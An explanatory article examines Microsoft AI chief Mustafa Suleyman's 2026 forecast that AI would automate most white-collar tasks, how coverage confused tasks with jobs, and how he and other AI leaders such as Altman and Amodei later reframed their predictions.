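# Microsoft's AI chief and the forecast that AI would automate white-collar work

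## What did Microsoft's AI chief predict in February 2026?

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks in white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. White-collar work is office and professional work that people do mostly at a computer, such as law, accounting, project management and marketing. Many outlets reported that he had made a forecast about jobs. In June Suleyman replied that he had said "tasks", which journalists called a walk-back. Whether he withdrew anything depends on his exact wording in February.

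### Suleyman and what Microsoft sells

Suleyman founded the AI laboratory DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and others, and later the start-up Inflection AI (Fortune, 2025). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, hired him in March 2024 to lead a new division called Microsoft AI (Neowin). In November 2025 he also took charge of a new superintelligence team there (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). (Superintelligence is a loose term for AI that equals or surpasses people across a broad range of fields.) A month after the forecast, Nadella and Suleyman told staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that Jacob Andreou, until then in charge of product and growth at Microsoft AI, would run the company's AI assistant, Copilot, while Suleyman concentrated on building models. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI on 7 December 2026, when he spoke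 at the conference that Lichtenberg (2026) covered in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*.

Microsoft has a large stake in office work. Its main product there is Microsoft 365, a subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and companies pay for one licence, or seat, per worker. On 28 January 2026, two weeks before the forecast, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 450 million paid commercial seats. Only 15 million of them, about 3%, had the paid version of Copilot, which works inside those programs. Herrera (2026), in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy*, put the share at about 4.5% in June, and on 29 July Microsoft (2026) reported over 30 million paid Copilot seats. The company also sells AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a series of steps towards a goal. One of these, Copilot Cowork, handles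 multi-step office tasks, and Microsoft bills for it partly by use. In October, in Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Nadella described Copilot as "the new OS for work", meaning its operating system.

### The interview

The forecast comes from a 21-minute video conversation with Roula Khalaf, the editor of the Financial Times. ARY News' *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026), published on Saturday 14 February, dates the video's publication to "Wednesday", which would be 11 February. Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), an unofficial but detailed summary, is dated 12 February.

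The newspaper's written article focused on Microsoft's plan to build its own most advanced models and rely less on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rather than on jobs. The two companies had restructured their relationship the previous October. The article's title and opening survive in OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties*. According to Stellar Moments, Khalaf and Suleyman also discussed medicine, China, AI consciousness and a social network for AI agents in the video.

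Suleyman made the office forecast while explaining artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that AI companies use in several incompatible ways. He split AGI into stages. "Professional-grade AGI" would be a system able to do most of what an ordinary professional does in a day, and he expected it in 12 to 18 months. He expected coordinated teams of such systems, able to run large institutions, in two or three years. The office forecast drew nearly all the attention, though it was the more modest of the two.

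There was other alarming news about office work that week. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026), a Fortune article of 13 February, discusses the interview alongside a sharp fall in software shares after Anthropic and OpenAI launched business agents. An essay by the AI researcher Matt Shumer, which compared the moment to the last weeks before the pandemic reached America, was circulating widely. Readers already knew of the 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

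### Two claims in two sentences

Suleyman made the forecast in two sentences, which The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes in full. (The Decoder is a news site unrelated to Decoder, the podcast on which he spoke in June.) In the first, he said he expected AI to reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". In the second, he referred to the work that people such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer, and said AI would fully automate "most of those tasks" within 12 to 18 months.

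The first sentence is about what AI can do, and the second is about what will happen in offices. A few definitions help separate these claims. A task is one unit of work with its own result, such as drafting a contract clause or reconciling an account. A job, or role, is the full set of tasks and responsibilities an employer pays a person to handle. A task is fully automated when AI does every part of it. Augmentation means that AI speeds up or improves work that a person still does and answers for. If software matches a company's invoices to its payments and an accountant checks every match, that is augmentation. If the matches go into the ledger unchecked, the task is fully automated, though the accountant may well still have a job.

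Suppose a model can draft a contract clause as well as a competent lawyer. A law firm still has to buy access to it, connect it to client files, settle confidentiality questions and decide who is liable for a bad clause. Until the firm also lets clauses go out without a lawyer reading them, it has augmented the task rather than automated it, however good the model is. A firm might reasonably take years to allow that, or never allow it.

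In early 2026 most offices were far from that point. Angelo cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters report, which found that lawyers, accountants and auditors were experimenting with AI on narrow tasks such as document review, with marginal gains in productivity. Microsoft's 3% is consistent with that finding, but it is a poor measure of total use. It leaves out rival products, and Microsoft reported that several times as many people used its workplace chat as had paid Copilot seats. A paid seat also doesn't show that anyone has handed over a task completely.

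Suleyman joined his two sentences with the word "So", as though automation followed from ability. That conclusion also requires employers to adopt the technology almost as soon as it works, and he gave no argument for that in either sentence. He used "most, if not all" when describing AI's performance but only "most" when describing automation. ARY News combined the two and overstated his forecast, reporting that he expected most, if not all, white-collar tasks to be automated.

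Counting from 11 February 2026, the forecast's window of twelve to eighteen months runs from 11 February to 11 August 2027. In early December 2026, ten months after the interview, that window had not yet begun. A fair test would wait until August 2027, the later limit.

It is less clear what to count on that day. "Most" presumably means more than half, but Suleyman did not specify a measure, and the forecast could come out true if we count tasks and false if we count hours. For example, a project manager might have ten regular tasks, six of which together take one day of a five-day week. If AI takes over those six, it has automated most of the tasks but only a fifth of the hours.

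### The reasons he gave

He based his forecast mainly on the growth of computing power, or "compute". According to Stellar Moments, he said that the compute used to train AI models had grown a trillionfold over 15 years and would grow another thousandfold in the next three. That means he expected growth to speed up from a little over sixfold a year to tenfold. He also described the link between investment in compute and gains in capability as steady and "pretty linear". According to Angelo, he concluded that with more compute, models would code better than most human coders.

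This is a respectable argument for the first claim. It is much less relevant to the second, because a thousand times more compute does not determine who is liable for the contract clause.

Suleyman cited software engineering as evidence that the change had already begun. He said engineers were using "AI-assisted coding for the vast majority of their code production". According to Stellar Moments' summary, he added that their own work had moved towards reviewing code, designing systems and debugging. That is a large change in a short time, but it is mostly augmentation, since engineers were still checking what the AI wrote. His best current example was therefore milder than the automation he predicted.

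He described medicine similarly. AI would make diagnosis "a largely solved problem", and doctors would spend their time on getting the right care to patients at the right moment and on emotional support. In a 22 May post for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), research fellow Michael Davis objected that caring for patients is already a doctor's most fundamental professional task. Davis has a point about the condescension, but the passage is useful evidence of what Suleyman meant, because it describes doctors keeping their jobs after AI takes over one of their central tasks, and he said it in February, before anyone had pressed him about jobs. The Decoder reports that Nadella also took a mild view, that AI might automate existing cognitive tasks and that new and more demanding ones would appear.

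Suleyman made one remark that bears on adoption. He said building a new AI model would become "like creating a podcast or writing a blog", and every institution, organisation and person would be able to have one designed to suit them. General-purpose models often fail in offices because they lack information about the firm's templates, its clients or how it codes expenses. If fitting a model to those details became cheap and quick, it would reduce one obstacle to turning AI's abilities into automation. Liability and trust would remain obstacles, as would the habit of having a second person check the work.

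### How the wording changed as it spread

The Financial Times itself used the word "tasks". Its post on X, which TechSpot reproduces, referred to most of the tasks that accountants, lawyers and other professionals currently undertake. *Microsoft AI chief thinks superintelligence is near, but won't take your job* (2026), the June episode of The Verge's Decoder, links to a Financial Times piece whose title also includes "white-collar tasks" but omits "most".

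Fortune went further. Its headline on 13 February gave 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI". Angelo's article underneath had the more careful version, with "most tasks", but it also opened by giving law and business graduates 18 months until they were "out of luck", which was Angelo's gloss and not Suleyman's prediction. Three days later the same story ran again as Allwork.Space's *Microsoft AI Chief Predicts All White-Collar Work Will Be Done By AI* (2026), with "By Next Year" added to the headline. The date is fair enough, since the whole window falls in 2027. The "all" is not. (By December Fortune was back to "most tasks", in Lichtenberg's article.)

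Other outlets wrote about jobs instead of tasks. TechSpot said Suleyman expected AI to replace "most white-collar jobs", on the same page as the newspaper's post about tasks. TechRadar's *I think we’re going to have a human-level performance* quoted his sentence about tasks in the headline, but then described AI replacing "job roles". Even The Decoder, whose headline kept both "most" and "tasks", began its report with the end of traditional white-collar work.

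Careless editors are only partly to blame for this. A lawyer who hears that AI will soon fully automate most of a lawyer's tasks will naturally wonder what paid work will be left, and Suleyman did not address that question in the two widely quoted sentences. But replacing "tasks" with "jobs" implies that the jobs themselves will disappear, which is a much bigger claim.

The forecast circulated again in May, although Suleyman had made no new statement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, included it in its public monitor of AI incidents and hazards in an entry dated 16 May, OECD's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs* (2026). The title refers to "jobs", although the AI-generated summary below it refers to "tasks". Fortune's story also reappeared, as Irish Examiner's *Microsoft AI chief says white-collar work will be automated by 18 months*,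 with a new line near the end saying, in effect, that the prediction had fared badly in the three months since it was made. It was too early to judge the forecast, because the period in which it predicted automation would not begin for about another nine months.

The reprint dated the interview only to "earlier this year" and repeated the forecast of automation "within the next year or 18 months". Counting 18 months from May would give a deadline of November 2027, three months too late. Davis noticed that the prediction was "getting another run" and was puzzled as to why. He pointed out to readers that 9 to 15 months were left.

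## What did he take back in June, and what did he keep?

In June 2026 Suleyman took back less than the headlines suggested. He denied having forecast the end of white-collar jobs, and he described the automation of office tasks in milder terms than he had in February. But he did not withdraw his timeline of 12 to 18 months. The headlines also left out his statement that in the longer run people would automate jobs and roles as well as tasks.

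Suleyman was speaking to Nilay Patel on Decoder, The Verge's interview podcast, in the 8 June episode, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*. They talked in the week of Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference, where Suleyman had just announced seven new models. Much of the conversation was about those models and Microsoft's changing relationship with OpenAI. Jobs came up after Patel had asked about public hostility to AI and Suleyman had complained that talk of a "job apocalypse" was unhelpful.

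### The exchange with Patel

Patel told Suleyman that he knew a very smart man with a far more aggressive view of all this, then revealed that the man was Suleyman himself, four months earlier. He read out Suleyman's February sentence about full automation and concluded from it that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people would not have jobs in a year's time. He asked whether that was still the timeline.

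"No, no, no. Hold on a sec," Suleyman replied. On its own, that sounds as if he was giving up the date. What he said next makes it clear that he was objecting to Patel's conclusion. He pointed out that the sentence Patel had just read contained the word "tasks", and that tasks were not jobs. Labour economists, he said, had a whole taxonomy for the parts of a role. His examples were sending an email, having a conversation with a colleague and putting together a PowerPoint. AI would increasingly automate "sub-tasks" like these, and the role would not necessarily go away. (The conversation with a colleague is an odd item on that list, since it is hard to see what would be left of it with no person taking part.)

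He said technology that was supposed to save effort had made everybody busier, more available and more stressed, which he called the "revenge effects of efficiency". He thought that this time people would probably spend less of the day on menial administration and more on creative work and judgment. They would also be able to try more ideas at once, because each would cost less to carry out.

Suleyman then offered Patel a harder question, about what work would look like in five, ten or fifteen years. Patel declined and went back to the sentence. He said it didn't distinguish between tasks and sub-tasks. It began with "white-collar work" and gave whole professions as examples, which Patel took to mean that most lawyers would have their jobs fully automated. But his next question was milder. He asked whether Suleyman still expected, on that timeline, that being a lawyer would look totally different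 because AI agents were doing the work.

Patel was half right, because the February sentence implies that legal practice will look very different by August 2027, but not that most lawyers will lose their jobs. If AI does most of what lawyers now do at a computer, their working day changes completely even if they all keep their jobs. Suleyman could have said yes to the milder question, about legal practice, without giving up any of his forecast. Instead, he answered that tasks were the work people did to get the overall job done, and that automating them would free people for the parts that needed human judgment.

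He appealed to labour economics a second time, saying that economists had used these definitions for many decades. He added that the point was "maybe too nuanced even for the Financial Times". That was unfair to the newspaper, which had kept his word "tasks" when other outlets had not. The appeal to economics supports his use of the word "task", but it proves less than he seemed to think, because it doesn't show whether a lawyer's job survives once most of its tasks are automated.

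### What the headlines left out

*Microsoft AI chief walks back comments about AI taking over white-collar work* (Roth, 2026) is The Verge's own news story about the episode. Roth quotes the February sentence in full, including the word "tasks", but introduces it as a statement about AI automating jobs. The summary under the headline says that AI will "help these workers complete tasks". Suleyman had made the stronger claim that AI would automate the sub-tasks, which means doing them for workers rather than helping workers do them.

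Other headlines went further. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* reported that he had taken back a claim that AI would replace office workers within 12 to 18 months. He had not made that claim, nor had he said he no longer believed AI would replace people. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* paired his remarks with Nadella's suggestion at Build that people should treat AI agents like human employees. CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction*, written for customer-service managers, more accurately called the interview "a correction of sorts".

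Within days, coverage had widened from Suleyman to the whole industry. On 11 June, Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, described him as the latest AI leader to walk back comments about job loss. On 16 June, Dellinger (2026), in *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*, wrote that technology executives' language had turned from warning to "what feels like pacification". The "(Publicly)" in the title suggests Dellinger doubted that the executives' private views had changed much.

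Many headlines made the forecast sound more alarming than it was in February, then overstated the reassurance in June. Both times they confused "most tasks" with "all jobs", so when Suleyman said he had meant only tasks, he seemed to be abandoning his forecast. Even the podcast episode's title, with its assurance that superintelligence "won't take your job", went further than Suleyman, who had said only that automating tasks does not "necessarily" remove the role.

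Readers of the headlines would have missed that Suleyman did not withdraw his timeline. Patel asked about it twice, and Suleyman never said that it had been wrong or that he wanted to change it. He defended his original sentence when he explained what he had meant by "tasks", saying "that was the intent". But he did not repeat the timeline either, so it would be an overstatement to say he renewed the forecast.

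The other is what he told Patel immediately after the jibe at the Financial Times, that the longer term was "going to be challenging". He said people could quibble over whether it would take a few years, a decade or 20 years, but they were going to automate more and more "work, tasks, jobs, roles, activity". The press reported that he had dropped a prediction about jobs in this interview, but he also made one there, and it was plainer than either of the two sentences that had caused the trouble in February.

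He went straight on to discuss who would own these systems, whom they would answer to, and how to avoid "ridiculous amounts of instability" during the transition. His concern about instability suggests that he expected office jobs to change substantially.

### February and June side by side

| | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI takes over | Most of the tasks that professionals do at a computer | "Sub-tasks", such as an email or a PowerPoint |
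| How far it goes | AI fully automates them | AI "increasingly" automates them, and the work gets faster |
| When | Within 12 to 18 months | No new date for the February forecast; a few years to 20 years for "tasks, jobs, roles" and the rest |
| What happens to jobs | No statement in the two sentences; doctors keep theirs in his example from medicine | Roles need not go away, but people will automate more of them over time |

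Suleyman says he was correcting a misreading, and there is good evidence for that. He did say "tasks" in February, and the doctors he described still had work to do after AI had taken over diagnosis. Others did misread him. Davis, in the UTS post, took the forecast to mean that office workers had 12 to 18 months before AI completely absorbed their jobs, and Patel put much the same conclusion to Suleyman directly. Suleyman was entitled to point to what he had said, and if he had done only that, "walk-back" would be the wrong term.

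That account explains the word "jobs", but not why his claims about tasks were so much weaker in June, which is a better reason to think he retreated. In February he predicted that AI would do most computer tasks from start to finish. In June he said that "the work can be done faster and more efficiently", which is how people usually describe augmentation. His examples, emails and slides, were also more modest. If AI did all of a law firm's emails and slides, the lawyers would still have to draft contracts and do research, the tasks that made the February forecast startling.

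Suleyman's response to Patel's milder question also supports the case for a retreat. If he still held his February view, he could easily have said that lawyers will have jobs, and that by next summer those jobs will be hard to recognise, but he didn't. He also listed tasks along with jobs and roles when he allowed that things might take 20 years. This could be read as extending his 18-month forecast more than tenfold.

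But an offhand list is weak evidence for that. The 20 years more naturally applies to everything he was describing, since he ended the sentence with "everything that we do." He mentioned his emails and slides to illustrate what economists mean by a task, not to make a new forecast.

Suleyman kept the argument behind the forecast. He gave Patel the same figures for the growth of computing power that he had given the Financial Times. He said more computing power would probably bring AI level with people on "many, many more tasks", as had just happened in coding. Patel objected that coding was a special case, because a computer can check whether code runs and a judge doesn't check a legal brief that way. Suleyman replied that much of what makes code good is a matter of taste or commercial judgment, and that models had got better at that too.

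Patel also pressed him on how he measured human-level performance. Suleyman cited the daily briefing that his AI assistant puts together from his messages, emails and documents, which he called "basically better than what my chief of staff can produce". His use of the present tense suggests that the chief of staff still had the job, which fits his distinction between tasks and jobs.

On balance, "a change of emphasis" is the best description. In February Suleyman was explaining how soon AI would be able to do professional work, while in June he was answering a question about people's livelihoods, so he talked about what would be left for them to do. He brought up the long-term outlook for work twice without being asked, which suggests he wasn't trying to avoid the subject. But he did soften the forecast in one respect, because in June he no longer said "fully", its boldest word, or described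 anything as definite.

### What he had said before

When Patel asked whether political pushback had changed the way he talked, Suleyman said his views had not changed in the past six months, citing the "very detailed book" he had written three years earlier.

A passage in Suleyman and Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* (2023) is much blunter on this subject than anything he said to Patel. It describes a talk Suleyman gave to about a dozen prominent technology founders and executives, a few years after he helped to start DeepMind in 2010. He told them that AI could put large numbers of people out of work, and described how machines had displaced labour in the past. More efficient ways of doing "specific tasks" come first, then "entire roles become redundant", and before long whole sectors need far fewer workers. He argued that AI would do the same to "intellectual manual labor" over the next few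 decades, long before robots replaced physical work. In the past new jobs had appeared as old ones went, but he asked what would happen if AI could do most of the new ones as well.

This passage shows that he was separating tasks from roles in print almost three years before anyone accused him of a walk-back, so he did not invent the distinction to get out of a difficulty. But it also undermines what he said in June, because in the book roles disappear as a result of machines taking over tasks. In June he used the automation of tasks to reassure people about their roles, and he mentioned the loss of roles only briefly, without explaining how it would happen.

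According to the book, Suleyman ended his talk to the founders with a picture of an angry crowd from The Simpsons and a warning that "the pitchforks are coming" for the people who make technology, and he got blank stares. The founders said that AI would create new demand and therefore new jobs, and that it would make people more productive. The book calls this kind of response "pessimism aversion", a tendency, especially among elites, to play down stories that seem too negative. The first part of Suleyman's answer to Patel was close to what the founders had once told him.

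He also left work out of his summary of the book, although Patel had been asking about it and the book's opening chapter names "disappearing jobs" among the shocks that will weaken nation-states. He listed the book's warnings about surveillance, concentrated power and wealth, the weakening of the state, threats to democracy and what it means to be a person. The phrase "revenge effects" also had a milder meaning on the podcast, where it referred to being too busy. In the book it is the title of a section on how inventors lose control of their inventions. Rowe (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, reprints the section's opening for the publisher, and the examples there include nuclear war and car accidents.

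Suleyman had also made a version of the forecast about ability before 2026. In the book, he expected AI to reach human-level performance "across a very wide range of tasks" within three years, or by about 2026. The forecast he gave the Financial Times was more specific and had a slightly later date.

His definition of AGI changed more than his expectations did. The book's glossary defines AGI as AI that is better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, and uses "artificial capable intelligence" for systems that can do many complex tasks but are far from fully general. On Decoder he defined AGI as AI that is "as good as most people at most things". Much of what he once placed on the way to AGI now counts as AGI, so his dates for "AGI" from different years refer to different things.

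The awkward part of his record is what he told CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, when he was still running Inflection AI. *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a ‘fundamentally labor replacing’ tool* (Daniel, 2024) reports that he called AI tools "fundamentally labor replacing" in the long term if left entirely to the market. He said they made existing operations cheaper, often by replacing the people who did them, but also made new operations possible, which could create jobs. But he expected AI to augment people and make them more productive "for the next couple decades", and thought the effect became an open question only after that.

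Two decades from January 2024 is 2044. Two years later he was predicting the full automation of most computer tasks by August 2027.

These statements can just about be reconciled. A lawyer who hands most tasks to AI and concentrates on the rest is, in a sense, an augmented lawyer. But for that to last until 2044, the remaining tasks would have to stay beyond AI's reach for nearly 17 years after it had taken the others, and Suleyman's expectations about computing power suggest they would not. A simpler explanation is that by February 2026 he had come to expect automation much sooner. In June he spoke in a relaxed tone about people freed from drudgery and a long run that might be 20 years away, which is closer to what he said at Davos than to what he told the Financial Times.

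Something similar appears in an interview from the previous November on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl. According to the notes to The Singju Post's transcript, *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025), he discussed how close AI was to human level on most knowledge tasks and what that meant for "structural unemployment by 2050", or joblessness caused by a lasting change in the economy rather than a temporary slump. AI would match people soon, but the question about mass unemployment concerned a date 25 years away.

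His claim to consistency therefore holds for the long term. Since at least 2023 he has said publicly that AI will replace a great deal of human labour if nobody intervenes, and he said something like it again in June. The claim is weaker for the near term, where his forecast changed from two decades of augmentation to 18 months of rapid automation, and he then made a statement with no date of its own. He told Patel only that his beliefs had not changed in six months, a period that excludes Davos but includes the February interview. Within that period, only his softer account of automation in June fits badly with an unchanged view.

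### The December version

On 7 December 2026 Suleyman made the forecast again, in different words, at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco. Lichtenberg reports that Suleyman told Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, that models would "exceed human-level performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks". He thought this was likely in 2027 and certain by 2028. Lichtenberg calls this forecast "slightly roomier" than the February one, which predicted full automation.

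Suleyman's June claim should be compared with his February sentence about ability, in which he said AI would reach human level on "most, if not all" professional tasks. The June claim is looser than his other February sentence, about automation, but in the June words that Lichtenberg quotes, he was talking about how well models would perform and said nothing about employers handing the work over.

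The new claim is narrower in scope than that sentence. "Many, if not most" is true if AI surpasses people at a third of the tasks, provided a third counts as many, whereas "most, if not all" requires more than half. "Digital knowledge work" also covers less than "professional tasks", which could include cross-examining a witness or walking round a building site. The standard has risen from matching people to exceeding them, though an employer deciding whether to automate a task would still have to settle who checks the work.

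The date is harder to compare, because "by '28" could mean by the start of 2028 or by the end of it. His February window closed in August 2027, so his latest date has slipped by either less than five months or more than sixteen. If he meant the end of 2028, the deadline was almost 25 months away ten months after the February forecast, compared with 18 months when he made it. His best guess has hardly moved, since the whole February window falls within 2027.

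The December forecast was therefore more cautious than the February one about how many tasks AI would master and how soon, the points he had changed least in June. The old confusion between jobs and tasks also persisted. Lichtenberg's article opens by saying that Suleyman thinks AI is about to get better than "you at your job", but his sentence was again about tasks.

He still expected AI to become much more capable. He told Kahn that training runs with a thousand times today's computing power were already "baked into the system", and that future models would be "incredible planners, decision makers with great judgment and taste", though in June he had told Patel that judgment was the part of the work AI would leave people free to do.

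## Which other AI leaders changed their message about jobs?

Two other chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had begun to sound calmer about jobs in the five weeks before Suleyman's June interview, and the press treated all three men as part of the same story. Altman said that he had been wrong. Amodei sounded hopeful at one event in May, then repeated his warning in an essay in June. Suleyman denied that his view had changed. Reporters also included Jim Farley, who runs Ford, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, but Farley has not withdrawn his forecast and Huang seems never to have made one of that kind.

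A speaker can sound friendlier about job losses without changing how many they predict or when. Most of the coverage did not distinguish a change in tone from a change in the forecast.

### Altman admitted an error

Matt Comyn, chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, interviewed Altman by video at a conference the bank held in Sydney on 26 May 2026. *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of a Reuters report, quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology when it launched ChatGPT in 2022 but "pretty wrong" about the social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by the time of the interview than it had. He said he was "delighted to be wrong" and that his "intuitions were just off".

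It is hard to say what Altman had got wrong, because his earlier statements were mixed. In a 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. By 2025 he was warning in public that many jobs would vanish completely, according to *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (roughly, "Altman admits a mistake, Amodei changes his tune"), a 2026 round-up on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Yet that summer TechRadar's *AI will leave a lot of white-collar people behind* listed OpenAI among the companies that thought such warnings overblown. None of these reports gives a number or a date from him. The best evidence of what he expected is therefore his own account in Sydney, and the error he described there was mainly about timing.

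Altman also addressed the scale of job losses, saying he did not expect the kind of "jobs apocalypse" that some companies in his industry "advocate or talk about". His evidence was an experiment in which he let AI answer his Slack messages and emails, announcing itself as "Sam's AI". He went back to writing some of the replies himself because people care about dealing with a person. But people who write to the head of OpenAI naturally want an answer from him. The same may not be true of the junior staff Altman had been worried about, since a client who receives a spreadsheet may have no idea which junior analyst made it.

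He also left himself room to return to his earlier warning. He recalled critics saying he could have spared the world a lot of gloom, and answered that he had seen a real risk worth talking about, "and it still may". He didn't finish the thought, but presumably meant that the job losses may still come.

Over the summer Altman also changed his mind about AI doing his own job. In October 2025 he had said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. On 28 July 2026 he told the podcast Invest Like the Best that people don't really want one, because they want to know who makes a company's decisions and whom to hold responsible. 凤凰网's *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗* (2026), on the Chinese news site also known as Ifeng, sets the two remarks side by side. It notes that in 2025 he had already imagined a human as the public face of the company while AI made the decisions,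 so the reversal is smaller than it looks. Software engineering was a better example. Altman said that a year earlier everyone had thought engineers were finished, and that they now type hardly any code line by line, but the work is still recognisably software engineering.

By October Altman was talking about large changes again. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*, reports an interview with Stanford's business school in which he said AI would do "huge numbers of tasks" better, cheaper and faster than people. He expected AI to handle "wide swaths" of current jobs entirely, at least as people do them today, though more slowly than many expect. That seems a bigger claim than Suleyman's February forecast, since it is about jobs. The qualification makes it much milder, because a job can continue in a different form, as software engineering had.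 Altman has moved the date back and ruled out a catastrophe, but he still expects AI to take over much paid work.

### What Amodei predicted in the first place

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) first published Amodei's warning on 28 May. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He also described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and a fifth of people have no job. He wanted governments and AI companies to stop "sugar-coating" the danger, and suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model.

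A year later, Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*, wrote that Amodei had predicted AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs. This greatly overstates his forecast, which was that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. At a company with 100 office staff, 20 of them in entry-level jobs, his forecast, applied evenly, would eliminate ten jobs rather than all 100.

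Some of the dramatic wording came from Axios. Its reporters used "wipe out" to paraphrase Amodei, and "bloodbath", which people associated with him for the next year, appears in their headline and commentary but not in their quotations of him.

Counted from publication, his forecast of one to five years runs from 28 May 2026 to 28 May 2030. When reporters wrote in early May 2026 that he had changed his message, even the earliest of those dates was still three weeks away.

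Amodei had restated the warning in January 2026, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, judged the essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the central sentence, in which Amodei expected that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years". "Will" is firmer than the "could" he used in 2025, but "disrupt" is weaker than "eliminate", since a job can change a great deal and still be done by a person. If the five years restarted in January, the end of the forecast period also moved about eight months later, to January 2031.

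In the same sentence he said AI might be more capable than everyone in only one or two years, so he was allowing for a delay of up to several years between AI reaching that capability and its effect on jobs. Suleyman included no such delay in his two sentences to the Financial Times a few weeks later.

### A hopeful May and a graver June

On 5 May 2026 Amodei appeared with Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic press briefing in Manhattan on financial services. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%, which grows to fill the working day and makes each person about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026) reported this as a change in his message in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*.

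Amodei credited the argument to two economists, Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, and leaned on two older ideas. One is the Jevons paradox, named after a British economist who noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because each unit of work had become cheaper. The other is Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. Put together, they suggest that cheaper legal work, say, would bring in more clients, and that the part only a lawyer could do would become the bottleneck task. (The argument needs buyers for all that extra output.)

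He was much more optimistic than the year before, but he did not withdraw the number or the date, and he soon qualified his optimism. He said AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, and that straining the economy more than usual might produce "this big disruption". Companies could do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity". He and Dimon both supported some form of wage assistance and government-funded retraining, which suggests they expected many people to lose by the change.

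Five weeks later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. He added in a footnote that the pace of AI may overwhelm the usual ways in which economies adapt, including the Jevons paradox, and referred readers to his January essay for the reasoning. He had therefore doubted the Jevons argument both before and after he used it on stage with Dimon in May, which makes that appearance look more like a change of emphasis for one audience than a change of mind.

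In his June essay, Amodei defended his warnings about jobs, writing that he had made them so that governments and companies could prepare, not because he was trying to be a "prophet of doom". He also called lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous", and said that Anthropic tries to help its customers do more with the staff they have. This reads like a reply to Altman's jibe about companies that "advocate" a jobs apocalypse, although Amodei named nobody. The round-up on 华尔街见闻 described the essay as Amodei's explanation of why his attitude had changed, but the essay contains no such explanation.

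Amodei's message changed between 2025 and June 2026. In the part of the essay about the economy he gave no share of jobs, unemployment rate or five-year limit, but he was now talking about lasting losses. Unemployment of 15% might mean a terrible few years from which people recover, as they have from recessions, but a permanent fall in the demand for labour would be worse. His remedies were correspondingly large, starting with wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If the losses proved big and permanent, he wanted long-term income support for a significant part of the labour force, perhaps as a universal basic income.

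At the same time, Anthropic announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy (Fortune, 2026). Its companion proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, include expanded unemployment insurance for "the 10% scenario", the lower end of the range Amodei forecast in 2025. Anthropic published these plans in the same week in June that headlines reported Amodei had gone back on his forecast.

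### Anthropic after June

In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market and did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented this as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. McCrory's view is evidence against the fast end of Amodei's range. But they could both turn out to be right, because McCrory's year ends in July 2027, almost three years before the slow end, and he allowed that the picture could change if AI began to automate innovation itself.

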